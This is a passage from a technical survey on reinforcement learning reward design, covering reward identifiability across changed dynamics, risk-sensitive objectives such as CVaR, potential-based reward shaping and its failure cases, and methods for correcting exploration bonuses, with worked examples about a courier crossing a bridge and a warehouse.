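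Engineers often train robots in a simulator whose dynamics differ somewhat from the real world's, and Skalse and colleagues apply their theorem to this case. If the simulated bridge fails once in 50 crossings and the real one once in ten, recording more demonstrations in the simulator won't help, but recording a different kind of data might. The table shows what unlimited data of each kind would reveal about x, y and the road's reward, z. The second, fourth and fifth rows assume that the analyst knows β, which sets how noisy the choices are.

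| Data from the simulator | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|
| The exact Q-function | 0.98x + 0.02y = 8, and z = 6 |
| Choices of a Boltzmann-rational courier | 0.98x + 0.02y − z = 2 |
| The optimal policy | 0.98x + 0.02y > z |
| People's noisy comparisons of whole runs | x, y and z, up to a shared constant |
| People's noisy comparisons of single steps with an empty stretch | x = 10, y = −90, z = 6 |

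Comparisons separate x from y because the people judging the runs can see whether the courier fell. Comparisons of whole runs leave a shared constant undetermined, but it doesn't affect the choice of a courier that must take one of the two routes. Comparisons can't determine the reward for transitions that never occur in the simulator, so if the simulated bridge never fails, the reward for falling could be anything. The results also depend on people's mistakes following the assumed formula exactly.

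Demonstrations become more informative when they come from more than one set of dynamics. Suppose the analyst watches Boltzmann-rational couriers on both the original and the worn bridge. Their choices give two equations:

0.98x + 0.02y − z = 2 and 0.90x + 0.10y − z = −6.

Subtracting one from the other gives x − y = 100, so x is 4 more than z and y is 96 less than z. The analyst has recovered the true rewards up to a shared constant. The second set of data is useful because its probability vector is independent of the first, which is also why the worn bridge's value could not be predicted from the first set. An action with k possible outcomes needs k sets of dynamics with independent probability vectors.

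*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies which dynamics to collect demonstrations under when demonstrations are hard to obtain but the environment is easy to change. For instance, a laboratory can easily alter the friction of an object in a robot's gripper, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The method first cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration under the dynamics that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and affect behaviour.

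The loss is the gap between the expert's performance and that of a policy trained on the learned reward. After the first phase, the worst loss across the available dynamics provably shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. For dynamics outside the available set, a second source of error is any aspect of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveals. Further demonstrations from the same set can't reduce this error.

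In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated random tasks with 20 states and five actions. They gave each learner 100 demonstrations from a pool of ten dynamics, then tested it on 1,000 unseen ones. When the ten differed very unevenly, the worst loss was 0.24 for a reward learned under a single set of dynamics, 0.20 for one learned by cycling through all ten, and 0.13 for one learned by active selection without the first phase. Directly copying the expert's behaviour under a single set of dynamics gave 0.20, so a reward learned under one set transferred worse than imitation. When the ten differed more evenly, cycling through them was almost as good as active selection (0.032 against 0.029), and both were far better than relying on one (0.18).

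Sometimes the most informative environment is one in which the task is impossible. In a second experiment with 100 mazes, active selection often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert moved at random in these mazes, which showed that no square it could reach was better than any other.

These results assume that the reward has the form R(s,a) and is the same under all the dynamics, which excludes outcome redistribution. The courier's averaged reward violates this assumption. The couriers behave as if the bridge were worth 2 more than the road when it is in its original condition and 6 less when it is worn, so no single action reward on the original states fits both cases. An analyst could fix this by adding a state for each outcome and learning the rewards of those states. Villin and colleagues also cite two other recent approaches. Hao and colleagues (2026) give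 guarantees for transferring a reward to a particular target environment, provided the original data cover the situations that arise there. Lazzati and Metelli accept that the data leave the reward ambiguous and select one that is robust to the ambiguity.

### When the worst cases matter

The second condition can fail even if the bridge never changes. A common way to express aversion to risk is *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, which is the average return over the worst fraction τ of runs. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, define it as

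CVaR = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ q(t) dt,

where q(t) is the return at quantile t, so that q(0.5), for example, is the median.

A courier judged on its worst 2% of runs, with the bridge in its original condition, chooses differently under the two rewards. Under the outcome reward, the worst 2% of bridge crossings are exactly the falls, so the bridge scores −90, the road scores 6, and the courier takes the road. Under the averaged reward, the bridge gives 8 in every run, so it still scores 8 and the courier takes it.

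The two rewards disagree even when the aim is only moderately cautious. For any τ of at least 0.02, the bridge scores 10 − 2/τ under the outcome reward. This is −10 for the worst 10% of runs and reaches the road's 6 only at τ = 0.5. Anyone who judges the courier on less than the worst half of its runs should therefore want it to take the road, but with the averaged reward it takes the bridge for every value of τ. Other ways of redistributing the reward give different results. For example, paying 6 for crossing and 106 for falling makes the worst 2% of bridge runs worth 6, the same as the road.

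### Averaged rewards in a warehouse

Ma and Yu measure risk by the chance that the total reward reaches a target. In their two-period stock-keeping problem, the warehouse starts empty, an order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, and each unit left at the end is worth 1. Sales and demand are as before, so ordering two units for the empty warehouse gives a reward of −8, 0 or 8, with an average of 0.

With a target of 7.5, the best possible chance of success is 0.6875 under the outcome reward and 0.25 under the averaged reward. The best first move under both rewards is to order two units. The table shows how the difference in chances arises.

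| Units sold in the first period | Probability | Outcome reward so far | Chance of reaching 7.5 | Averaged reward so far | Chance of reaching 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −8 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging reverses the order of the outcomes. A manager who sells both units at once has actually earned 8 and can stop ordering, but the averaged reward does not count those sales. A manager who sells nothing still has two units, and the averaged reward for starting a period with two units is 8, whatever the customers then buy. Under the averaged reward, the manager can therefore reach the target only by selling nothing in the first period. For a target of 9, the best chances are 0.3125 and 0.1875.

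Ma and Yu's later experiment uses the version of the warehouse with no final period and a discount factor of 0.95. The manager always orders enough to bring the stock up to two. Ma and Yu simulated the distribution of returns and compared it with two estimates, one based on the averaged reward and the other on an augmented task that keeps the outcomes separate. The largest gap between the estimated and simulated cumulative distributions was about 0.145 for the averaged reward and 0.012 for the augmented task. They also calculated the best chance of reaching each possible target under any deterministic policy, and the results for the averaged reward and the augmented task differed by as much as 0.150.

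The estimate from the averaged reward was too narrow. Ma and Yu explain this by dividing the variance of a single reward into two parts:

Var(R) = E[Var(R | s,a)] + Var(R̄(s,a)).

The first part is the spread of outcomes around the average for each state and action, and the second is the spread of those averages. Averaging removes the first part. In the warehouse, after the first period, the averaged reward is 0, 1 or 6 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so its variance is 5.5. Random sales add another 32, so averaging cuts the variance of each reward from 37.5 to 5.5. The effect on the discounted total is smaller, because high sales in one period lead to a larger order in the next and the two partly cancel. The total's standard deviation falls from about 12.1 to 7.1.

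This argument applies to single rewards, but totals can behave differently. Suppose a lender makes a loan of 10 with probability one half and always gets it back on the next step, without interest or discounting. Its total is 0 in every run. The averaged reward is −5 on the first step whether or not there is a loan, and 10 on the second step if there was one, so the total becomes 5 or −5. Averaging has added a risk that the original task didn't have, so results from an averaged reward can overstate risk as well as understate it.

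### Keeping the whole distribution

Ma and Yu's remedy is the augmentation described earlier, in which each state records the last transition. To prove that it preserves the distribution of returns, they first show that every run of the original task corresponds to one run of the new task with the same return. They then show that the two runs are equally likely. The policy in the new task ignores the extra record and chooses actions as the original policy would in the current state. Each further step therefore multiplies the probability of both runs by the same probabilities of the action, the next state and the reward. By induction, corresponding runs of any length are equally likely.

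For a fixed policy the construction is simpler, because the states need only record pairs (s,s'). The warehouse has nine of them. Ma and Yu could then use a formula that Sobel published in 1982 for the variance ψ of the return when the reward depends only on the state:

ψ(s) = θ(s) + γ² Σ P(s' | s) ψ(s'), where θ(s) = Σ P(s' | s) [R(s) + γV(s')]² − V(s)².

Here θ(s) is the variance due to the next step alone. Augmentation lets us use this formula unchanged, but replacing R(s) with R(s,s') inside the sum also gives the correct standard deviation of 12.1 on the original three states. Augmentation is more valuable with methods or software that accept only simple rewards and that nobody wants to rewrite. Ma and Yu give Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the Q-function from experience, as a case where augmentation is needed, because a risk measure based on averages alone describes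 the wrong distribution.

### Choosing actions for the sake of the distribution

Preserving the distribution of returns is not enough to find the policy with the best distribution, because the policy must also depend on the reward earned so far. Suppose the two-period warehouse is empty with one period to go, and the target is 7.5. In this state, a manager who has already earned 8 should order nothing, but one who has earned 0 should order two units and hope to sell both.

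Ávila Pires and colleagues supply this information by adding a quantity called *stock* to the state (it has nothing to do with goods in a warehouse). It begins at a chosen value c₀ and changes with each reward:

c_{t+1} = (c_t + r_{t+1})/γ.

If G_t is the return from time t onwards, this rule ensures that c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(c_t + G_t) at every step. The agent can therefore work towards a good distribution of c₀ + G₀ by considering only its current stock and future rewards. In the warehouse, which has no discounting, an initial stock of −7.5 makes the current stock equal to the manager's earnings minus the target, which is 0.5 for the manager who has earned 8 and −7.5 for the one who has earned nothing.

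The method allows the reward to depend on the outcome, and the designer should give it the outcome reward. If the designer averages the courier's rewards first, the stock rises by 8 even after a fall, and the agent has no record of the fall.

To maximise CVaR, Ávila Pires and colleagues adapt a result that Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011. The best achievable CVaR is the maximum over c₀ of

−c₀ + (1/τ) · max E[min(c₀ + G, 0)],

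where the inner maximum runs over policies. The expression inside the expectation counts only shortfalls below the threshold −c₀. For the courier with τ = 0.02, the road does best with a threshold of 6, which gives a value of 6. The bridge gives −90 for any threshold between −90 and 10, and less for any other. These are the scores found earlier.

For a fixed c₀, an ordinary reward can express the inner problem once the state includes the stock. With a threshold of 6, the construction by Ávila Pires and colleagues gives the courier a reward of min(r − 6, 0) + 6, where r is the original reward. A safe crossing now earns 6 instead of 10, a fall still earns −90, and the road still earns 6. The bridge's expected reward is 0.98 × 6 + 0.02 × (−90) = 4.08, so an agent that maximises expected return takes the road. Under fixed dynamics, averaging these new rewards doesn't change the agent's behaviour,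 because the cap at 6 has already removed the gains that offset the falls. Averaging the original rewards before applying the cap would give 6 for both routes.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that such a conversion exists only if the objective is the expected value of a function f of c₀ + G and multiplying all returns by γ never reverses a preference. One objective outside this class treats any chance of a negative total as equally unacceptable. The bridge would then fail whether it collapsed once in fifty crossings or once in a million, and no ordinary reward of this kind reproduces that judgement. A planning method that works with whole distributions can still optimise this objective in tasks with a limited number of steps and no discounting. The same approach can also train an agent to reach a particular return rather than the highest one. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single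 agent that could finish the video game Pong with various chosen scores, depending on its initial stock.

Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025), in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation*, allow a wider range of objectives in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Their objective H can be any function of the joint distribution of the final state and the total reward, subject to a continuity condition. They treat the distribution F over states and rewards so far as the state of a larger problem, in which each "action" π is a complete rule for choosing actions. Working backwards from the end, they solve

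J_n(F) = max_π J_{n+1}(T^π F), with J_N = H,

where T^π F is the distribution one step later if the agent follows π. The resulting policy needs to know only the time, the current state and the reward so far, though it may have to randomise. The drawback is that even a small task has infinitely many possible distributions, so solving the larger problem can be hard.

Their model also starts from rewards of the form R(s,a), with a separate reward for the final state. If a designer enters the averaged 8 for the bridge, the total reward is 8 whether the courier crosses safely or falls, so the bridge has no risk under a measure based on that total. To use the method for a cautious courier, the designer first has to include the outcome in the states and assign the −90 to the fall.

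## Adding bonuses and penalties without changing the best policy

Some tasks give a reward only at the end. A robot looking for one square in a large maze may take thousands of steps before it earns anything, and until then its algorithm has nothing to learn from. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called *reward shaping*. The agent trains on R + F, where F is the added reward, but the designer still judges its behaviour by R. Unlike averaging and augmentation, which leave every policy's expected return unchanged, shaping changes what individual actions earn, so a badly chosen F can make a different policy the best one.

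### Scaling and constants

Doubling the courier's rewards didn't change the ordering of policies, and neither does multiplying them by any positive number, whatever the dynamics. In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward also preserves the ordering, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to every return. But if the agent's actions affect how long a run lasts, adding a constant can change the ordering, because a positive constant favours longer runs and a negative one favours shorter runs.

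Suppose an agent, with no discounting, can finish at once for a reward of 10 or wander until time runs out after 20 steps and get nothing. With an extra 1 for every step, finishing at once is worth 11 and wandering is worth 20. Finishing on the last step is worth 30, so the best plan is now to delay finishing until then. A negative constant can instead make the agent end the episode too early. If a goal worth 10 is 20 steps away and a pit worth −5 is one step away, a penalty of 1 per step makes the total −10 for reaching the goal and −6 for jumping into the pit. Adding 5 to all of the courier's rewards earlier left the best policy unchanged only because every choice took exactly one step.

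In a discounted task, the designer can fix this by continuing to add the constant c after the run has ended. *Calculus on MDPs* treats a terminal state as one that leads back to itself forever. If the agent keeps receiving c there, every run again gains the same total. In practice, the designer adds c/(1 − γ), instead of c, to the reward for the last step. When c = 1 and γ = 0.9, this amount is 10.

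### Paying for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning rewards whenever it rode towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a similar case in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

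Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to four squares in a row with a goal beyond the last. Each step between squares gives a reward of −1, entering the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each step to the right. A step right now gives 2 and a step left still gives −1, so going right and back gives a total of 1 instead of −2. The direct route from the first square gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Each detour adds 1 to that total, and the agent can always make another, so it has no reason ever to enter the goal.

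Discounting can hide the mistake. In this example, going back and forth beats entering the goal only if γ is above about 0.995. A designer who tests the bonus with γ = 0.99 will see it work, and may be surprised when an agent with a higher γ never enters the goal.

### Potential shaping

The obvious repair is to charge 3 for each step to the left, so that going right and back costs 2 again. This amounts to giving the squares the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and paying the agent for any change in value. With discounting, the repair needs an adjustment. If γ = 0.9, a step that pays 3 followed by a step that costs 3 is worth 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, so the loop is profitable again. Potential shaping therefore discounts the value of the next state:

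F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Moving from the first square to the second now earns a bonus of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and moving back incurs a penalty of 3. The discounted total for the loop is 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.

To see what F does to a whole run, add up its discounted payments over T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. The last term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Shaping then changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence because it doesn't choose its starting state.

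A loop can earn a nonzero shaping reward, although this result is commonly misread to mean that it can't, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. For example, going from the second square to the first and back earns −3 + 0.9 × 2.7 = −0.57. But the agent can't avoid this loss by acting differently, because every endless run from the second square has a shaping total of −3.

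The derivation doesn't use the transition probabilities, so potential shaping, unlike averaging, remains harmless when the bridge wears out. The derivation also holds for each run, not just for the average. If the starting state is fixed, shaping shifts every return by the same amount, so a courier judged on its worst 2% of runs would still choose the road.

Starting the same sum from any state gives Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) for every policy, where Q' and V' are the values under R + F. The advantages don't change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

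V⋆ is a good choice of Φ. By these formulas, it makes the optimal value of every state under R + F zero and the average shaped reward of each action equal to its advantage under optimal play, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows V⋆ before solving the task, but a rough estimate may help. In the grid experiments that Klassen describes, each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, so the estimate is −(distance to the goal)/0.8. Forbes and colleagues report that shaping of this kind sped up learning in a grid with a series of goals.

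### Why no other bonus is safe for all dynamics

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that any other added reward can make the agent's policy suboptimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

The converse is plausible because a bonus F is safe for every R only if every policy has the same expected return under F. Suppose these returns differ, and let the original reward be R = −F/2. The best policy under R has the lowest expected return under F. Shaping changes the reward to R + F = F/2, so the best policy is now the one with the highest expected return under F. To be safe for all dynamics as well, F must give every policy the same expected return whatever the transition probabilities, and only potential shaping does this.

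The designer usually knows something about the dynamics, for instance that a robot can't walk through walls. *Calculus on MDPs* proves that the converse still holds given this kind of knowledge, as long as, whenever a state can lead to two different next states, the agent may be able to choose between them as far as the designer knows.

Outcome redistribution is also safe if the designer knows the exact probabilities, but only until those probabilities change, as they did on the worn bridge.

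### Runs that end

If a run stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish. The agent's actions affect where and when the run ends, so this term can change the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. After shaping, the return is 1,000γ for reaching the first state and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second. With γ = 0.9, these returns are 900 and 109. The agent prefers the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though its original reward is 0.

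Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final step. He now points out that this only moves the problem to the step before. Suppose the agent has to pass through a state with a potential of 1,000 to reach the worthless goal, and through one with a potential of 10 to reach the good goal. With γ = 0.9, entering these states gives shaping rewards of 900 and 9. If the final step has no shaping reward, the totals are 900 and 9 + 0.9 × 100 = 99, so the agent still chooses the worthless goal.

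His solution is to set Φ to zero wherever a run stops. The final step then brings a penalty of 1,000 on one route and 10 on the other. Discounting reduces these penalties to 900 and 9, exactly what the agent gained on the step before. If a time limit cuts a run short, the state where it stops also counts as having zero potential, even if it has a different potential when the agent passes through it.

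The fix for adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. Setting Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every non-terminal state adds c to the reward at each step before the last. If Φ is zero at the end, the last step adds c/(1 − γ), which is the finishing reward found earlier.

With several agents, a nonzero potential in a final state can create a new *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Grześ considers a game in which the first agent can either secure a reward of 9 for both agents or move to a second stage, where matching choices give a reward of 10 and mismatched ones −10. If the final state for a mismatch kept a potential of 30, then without discounting the total reward for a mismatch would be 20 (−10 + 30), and both agents would aim for it.

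### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that, for some common algorithms, potential shaping does the same job as a good first guess at the Q-function. Q-learning updates its estimate after each step by

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)],

where r is the reward, α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the next actions a'. Wiewiora compares two learners with the same experience. One receives shaping rewards. The other doesn't, but its initial estimates are higher by Φ(s).

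In the courier example, suppose Φ is 5 at the start and 0 in both final states, and α = 0.1. The shaped learner's estimate for the bridge starts at 0. It receives 10 − 5 = 5 for a safe crossing, so its error is 5 and its estimate rises to 0.5. The unshaped learner's estimate starts at 5 and it receives 10, so its error is also 5 and its estimate rises to 5.5. The gap between their estimates remains Φ(s) after every update. Because the gap is the same for all actions in a state, the two learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values, as greedy and Boltzmann agents do.

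For such a learner, potential shaping can change how quickly it learns but not what it eventually learns. A badly chosen potential can make learning slower. Wiewiora cites results showing that an agent whose initial Q-values are too low may need exponentially many steps to find a goal, whereas high initial values keep the number polynomial in deterministic tasks.

### Potentials for actions

People often have advice about actions, such as "take the bridge", that doesn't fit a potential for states. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method in 2003 by letting Φ depend on the action too:

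F = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a),

where a' is the agent's next action. The intermediate terms still cancel, but the remaining term is −Φ(s₀,a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. The learned values are now Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a), so the agent has to add Φ(s,a) back each time it chooses an action.

Suppose the designer gives the bridge a potential of 5 and the road a potential of 0. Before learning, both Q' values are 0, so adding the potentials gives scores of 5 and 0, and the courier tries the bridge first. After learning, Q' is 8 − 5 = 3 for the bridge and 6 for the road. Adding the potentials back gives 8 and 6, the correct Q-values. Without adding them back, the courier would take the road, even though the designer meant to encourage the bridge.

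Potentials can also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel if F = γΦ_{t+1}(s') − Φ_t(s), because the potential added when the agent enters a state is then the same one subtracted when it leaves.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Action potentials are awkward to write by hand. If an expert wants to encourage an action in two successive states and gives it a potential of 1 in both, the difference between them is 0 without discounting and the advice disappears. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, instead let the expert write the advice as an ordinary reward, R†(s,a), and had the agent learn a suitable potential. The agent treats −R† as a second reward and estimates its Q-function, Φ, alongside the main one. Once Φ has settled for a given policy, it satisfies

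Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γE[Φ(s',a')].

Rearranging gives E[γΦ(s',a')] − Φ(s,a) = R†(s,a), so the shaping reward equals the advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that the agent needs no correction at decision time if Φ starts at zero.

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the far corner. The advice gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. When they added it directly to the reward, the agent found a loop that kept earning this bonus and got worse over time. With the learned potential, it reached the goal sooner than an agent without advice. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, adding the advice directly did less harm because the aim is to keep the pole balanced for as long as possible. But it still favoured the wrong behaviour, because it rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned, and an agent that kept the pole perfectly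 upright would have received no bonus.

The claim about the correction is wrong. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) repeated the derivation from an arbitrary time t and found that the agent must add back the current potential Φ_t, not the initial one. Starting the potential at zero removes the correction only for the first action of the first run. The formula for the average shaping reward also shows that there must be an error, because if shaping adds R† on average and the agent corrects for nothing, it is in effect training on R + R†, the combination that produced the loop.

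The original experiments didn't reveal the error because the advice pointed towards the goal. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a two-by-two grid, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 1 from the expert for moving away from it. With γ = 0.3, if the agent trains on the sum of the two rewards, stepping away and back for ever gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10, slightly more than the 1 for entering the goal. The uncorrected method failed to find the best policy, even with more exploration, but the corrected method found it.

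The corrected method learned more slowly with good advice than an agent without any. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative during training. The agent therefore adds back a lower number than the one it used to calculate the shaping rewards, which discourages the advised action.

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns Q from R and, separately, Φ from −R†, then chooses the action with the highest Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a). The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the advice affects early exploration but not the final policy. PIES learned faster than the unadvised agent when the advice was good and recovered when it was bad. But on the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues set the fading time to suit the advice, using 50 episodes for good advice and five for bad. A designer who doesn't know in advance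 how good the advice is can't set the fading time this way.

### Bonuses for exploration

Many agents receive bonuses for exploring, which researchers call *intrinsic motivation*. One method, random network distillation (RND), rewards the agent for reaching situations that a second neural network predicts badly. This bonus depends on everything the agent has seen during training, so no fixed potential can express it. Exploration bonuses can also distract the agent. In one well-known experiment, an agent in a maze kept watching a screen of random images because it could never learn to predict them.

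Forbes and colleagues handle these bonuses by making the agent repay them. Their first method, *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), pays the bonuses F₀, F₁, … as usual until the final step of a run, then deducts

F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ.

With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 on the first three of four steps, the final deduction is 1.37 + 1.23 + 1.11 ≈ 3.72. Discounted to the start, the deduction is 2.71, which equals the total discounted value of the three bonuses.

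The guarantee requires that no bonus depends on later actions. The bonuses the agent has already earned are then fixed by the time it acts, and so are their deductions. The bonus for the present action will come with its own deduction. Most exploration bonuses meet this requirement, but one based on "empowerment", which measures how much control the agent's future actions will have, does not.

A perfect planner would ignore bonuses that are later deducted in full. PBIM helps only because a real agent takes time to connect an early bonus with a deduction at the end, and explores in the meantime. This delay can also mislead the agent. If all bonuses are positive, it may at first learn that the end of a run is bad, even when the goal is there. A normalised version reduces this effect by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus.

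*Generalised reward matching* (GRM) allows earlier repayment. A function m(t,t') specifies what share of the bonus from step t' the agent repays at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the run, and the agent cannot repay a bonus before receiving it. Repaying everything at the end gives PBIM, while repaying each bonus immediately cancels it. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM can reproduce any potential-based bonus that meets their condition for preserving the optimal policies. In two small test environments, MiniGrid DoorKey and Cliff Walking, both methods stopped the agent from settling on a bad policy and sometimes sped up training.

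### Correcting only the bonuses that would change the best action

Repayment makes the total bonus the same whatever the agent does, which is more than the best policy requires. A bonus of 1 for taking the road would raise the road's worth from 6 to 7, and the courier would still prefer the bridge at 8. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, build on this observation with a method called ADOPS. It enforces two conditions:

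- All policies that are optimal under the true reward have equal value once the bonuses are included.
- Every action that is suboptimal under the true reward remains strictly worse than the optimal ones.

The method needs separate value estimates for the true reward (V_E and Q_E) and the bonuses (V_I). For an action that leads to s' and earns a bonus F, it calculates

Ω = V_E(s) − Q_E(s,a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s') − F.

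Ω is the amount that, if added to the bonus, would make the action exactly as good as the current policy when both kinds of reward count. If Q_E is below V_E, meaning the action is worse than the policy's average on the true reward, the method adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number. This lowers the bonus only if the action would otherwise look at least as good as the policy. If Q_E is at least V_E, the method adds max(0, Ω), which raises the bonus only if the action would otherwise look worse than the policy.

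Suppose a courier that already takes the bridge would get a bonus of 5 for the road and none for the bridge. The road's total would be 11, more than the bridge's 8. Ω = 8 − 6 + 0 − 0 − 5 = −3, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 2, which brings the road's total to just under 8. If the bonus is 1, Ω is positive and ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged. The best policy stays the same, but the order of the other policies can change. For example, a courier that sometimes takes the bridge and otherwise stays put may now rank below one that takes the road.

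In practice the courier has to estimate these values. If a few early falls lead it to value the bridge at 4, the method will treat the bridge as the worse action. It may then cut the bonus for the bridge and raise the one for the road, so the courier gets less of the experience it needs to correct its mistake. The proof assumes accurate values, but extends to estimates with bounded errors. It also assumes that training never settles on an "unstable" policy, which the agent could improve by changing its action in a single state.

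The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely earns any points without an exploration bonus. Forbes and colleagues used RND as the bonus and compared each method with RND alone.

| Method | Runs | Result in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | 1 per version | never scored |
| GRM, repaying after one step | 10 per version | scored less than RND alone (p = 0.009 normalised, 0.031 otherwise) |
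| PIES | 20 | did well at first, then fell as the bonus faded and never recovered |
| ADOPS | 20 | scored more than RND alone on average |
| ADOPES (ADOPS phased in gradually) | 20 | scored more than RND alone (p = 0.038) |

PBIM failed because the deduction grows exponentially with the length of the run. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 earned 1,000 steps before the end leads to a deduction of about 23,000. This doesn't change the discounted return, but the deduction is far larger than anything else the network has to learn.

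The success of ADOPES also shows how much the method depends on good estimates. Because the estimates are poor early in training, ADOPES starts with the uncorrected bonuses and increases the weight of the correction from 0 to 1. It was the best method overall, and the only one for which Forbes and colleagues report a statistically significant lead over RND. One game is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but in this game PBIM, GRM and PIES did not help the agent find a better policy than the unprotected bonus did, even though all three preserve the optimal policy in theory.

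### Which guarantee needs which assumption

The table draws on Bahrpeyma, who compares the assumptions behind these theorems, and adds action potentials and PIES.

| Method | What the guarantee requires | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed potential | Φ bounded, and zero where runs end | the ordering of all policies, under any dynamics |
| Changing potential | the same, and each state keeps one potential from arrival to departure | the same ordering, if the state includes whatever Φ depends on |
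| Action potential | the agent adds the current Φ(s,a) back when choosing | the optimal policies |
| PIES | advice fades to nothing with enough training left | the optimal policies at the end of training |
| PBIM | runs end, and no bonus depends on later actions | the optimal policies |
| GRM | the same, and the agent repays each bonus in full and never early | the optimal policies |
| ADOPS | accurate values, and training settles on a stable policy | the optimal policies |

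If a potential changes on a fixed timetable, the state only needs to include the time as well. But if Φ comes from the agent's own value estimates, the state has to include the agent's memory and parameters. Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee for this enlarged process doesn't imply that the original task's optimal policies stay optimal. Lidayan and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker result for potentials that depend on the agent's history. If such a potential is bounded and only rises during training, the agent's policy eventually comes within any chosen margin of the optimum.

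Many algorithms store old transitions and learn from them repeatedly, which causes another problem. If the potential has changed since a transition was stored and the program updates Φ(s') but not Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. Updating both restores ordinary potential shaping, but the reward then changes slightly whenever the potential does, and the theorem doesn't show that the learner will converge.

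Most of these theorems are about the task and don't establish how well a particular algorithm will learn it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that, on a humanoid robot, potential shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary bonuses, but was much less sensitive to the size of the bonuses. Bahrpeyma also cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning with neural networks, although in theory the constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

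## Why sharing a best policy is a weak guarantee

Several methods in the previous section guarantee only that the best policy under the altered reward is also the best under the original. That is enough if the agent finds the best policy and follows it exactly. Most learning agents end up with a less than optimal policy, and the guarantee puts almost no limit on what that policy does.

### How much the condition allows

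Skalse and colleagues call a change of reward an *optimality-preserving transformation* if it keeps the same optimal actions in every state. The condition given in the first section, which uses a function ψ of the state, also works as a recipe for writing down every reward R₂ that has the same optimal policies as R₁:

1. Give each state any value ψ(s).
2. Give each action a gap g(s,a), which is zero for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and any positive number for the rest.
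3. Set the averaged reward to ψ(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s,a) ψ(s') − g(s,a).
4. Divide this average among the outcomes in any way that preserves it.

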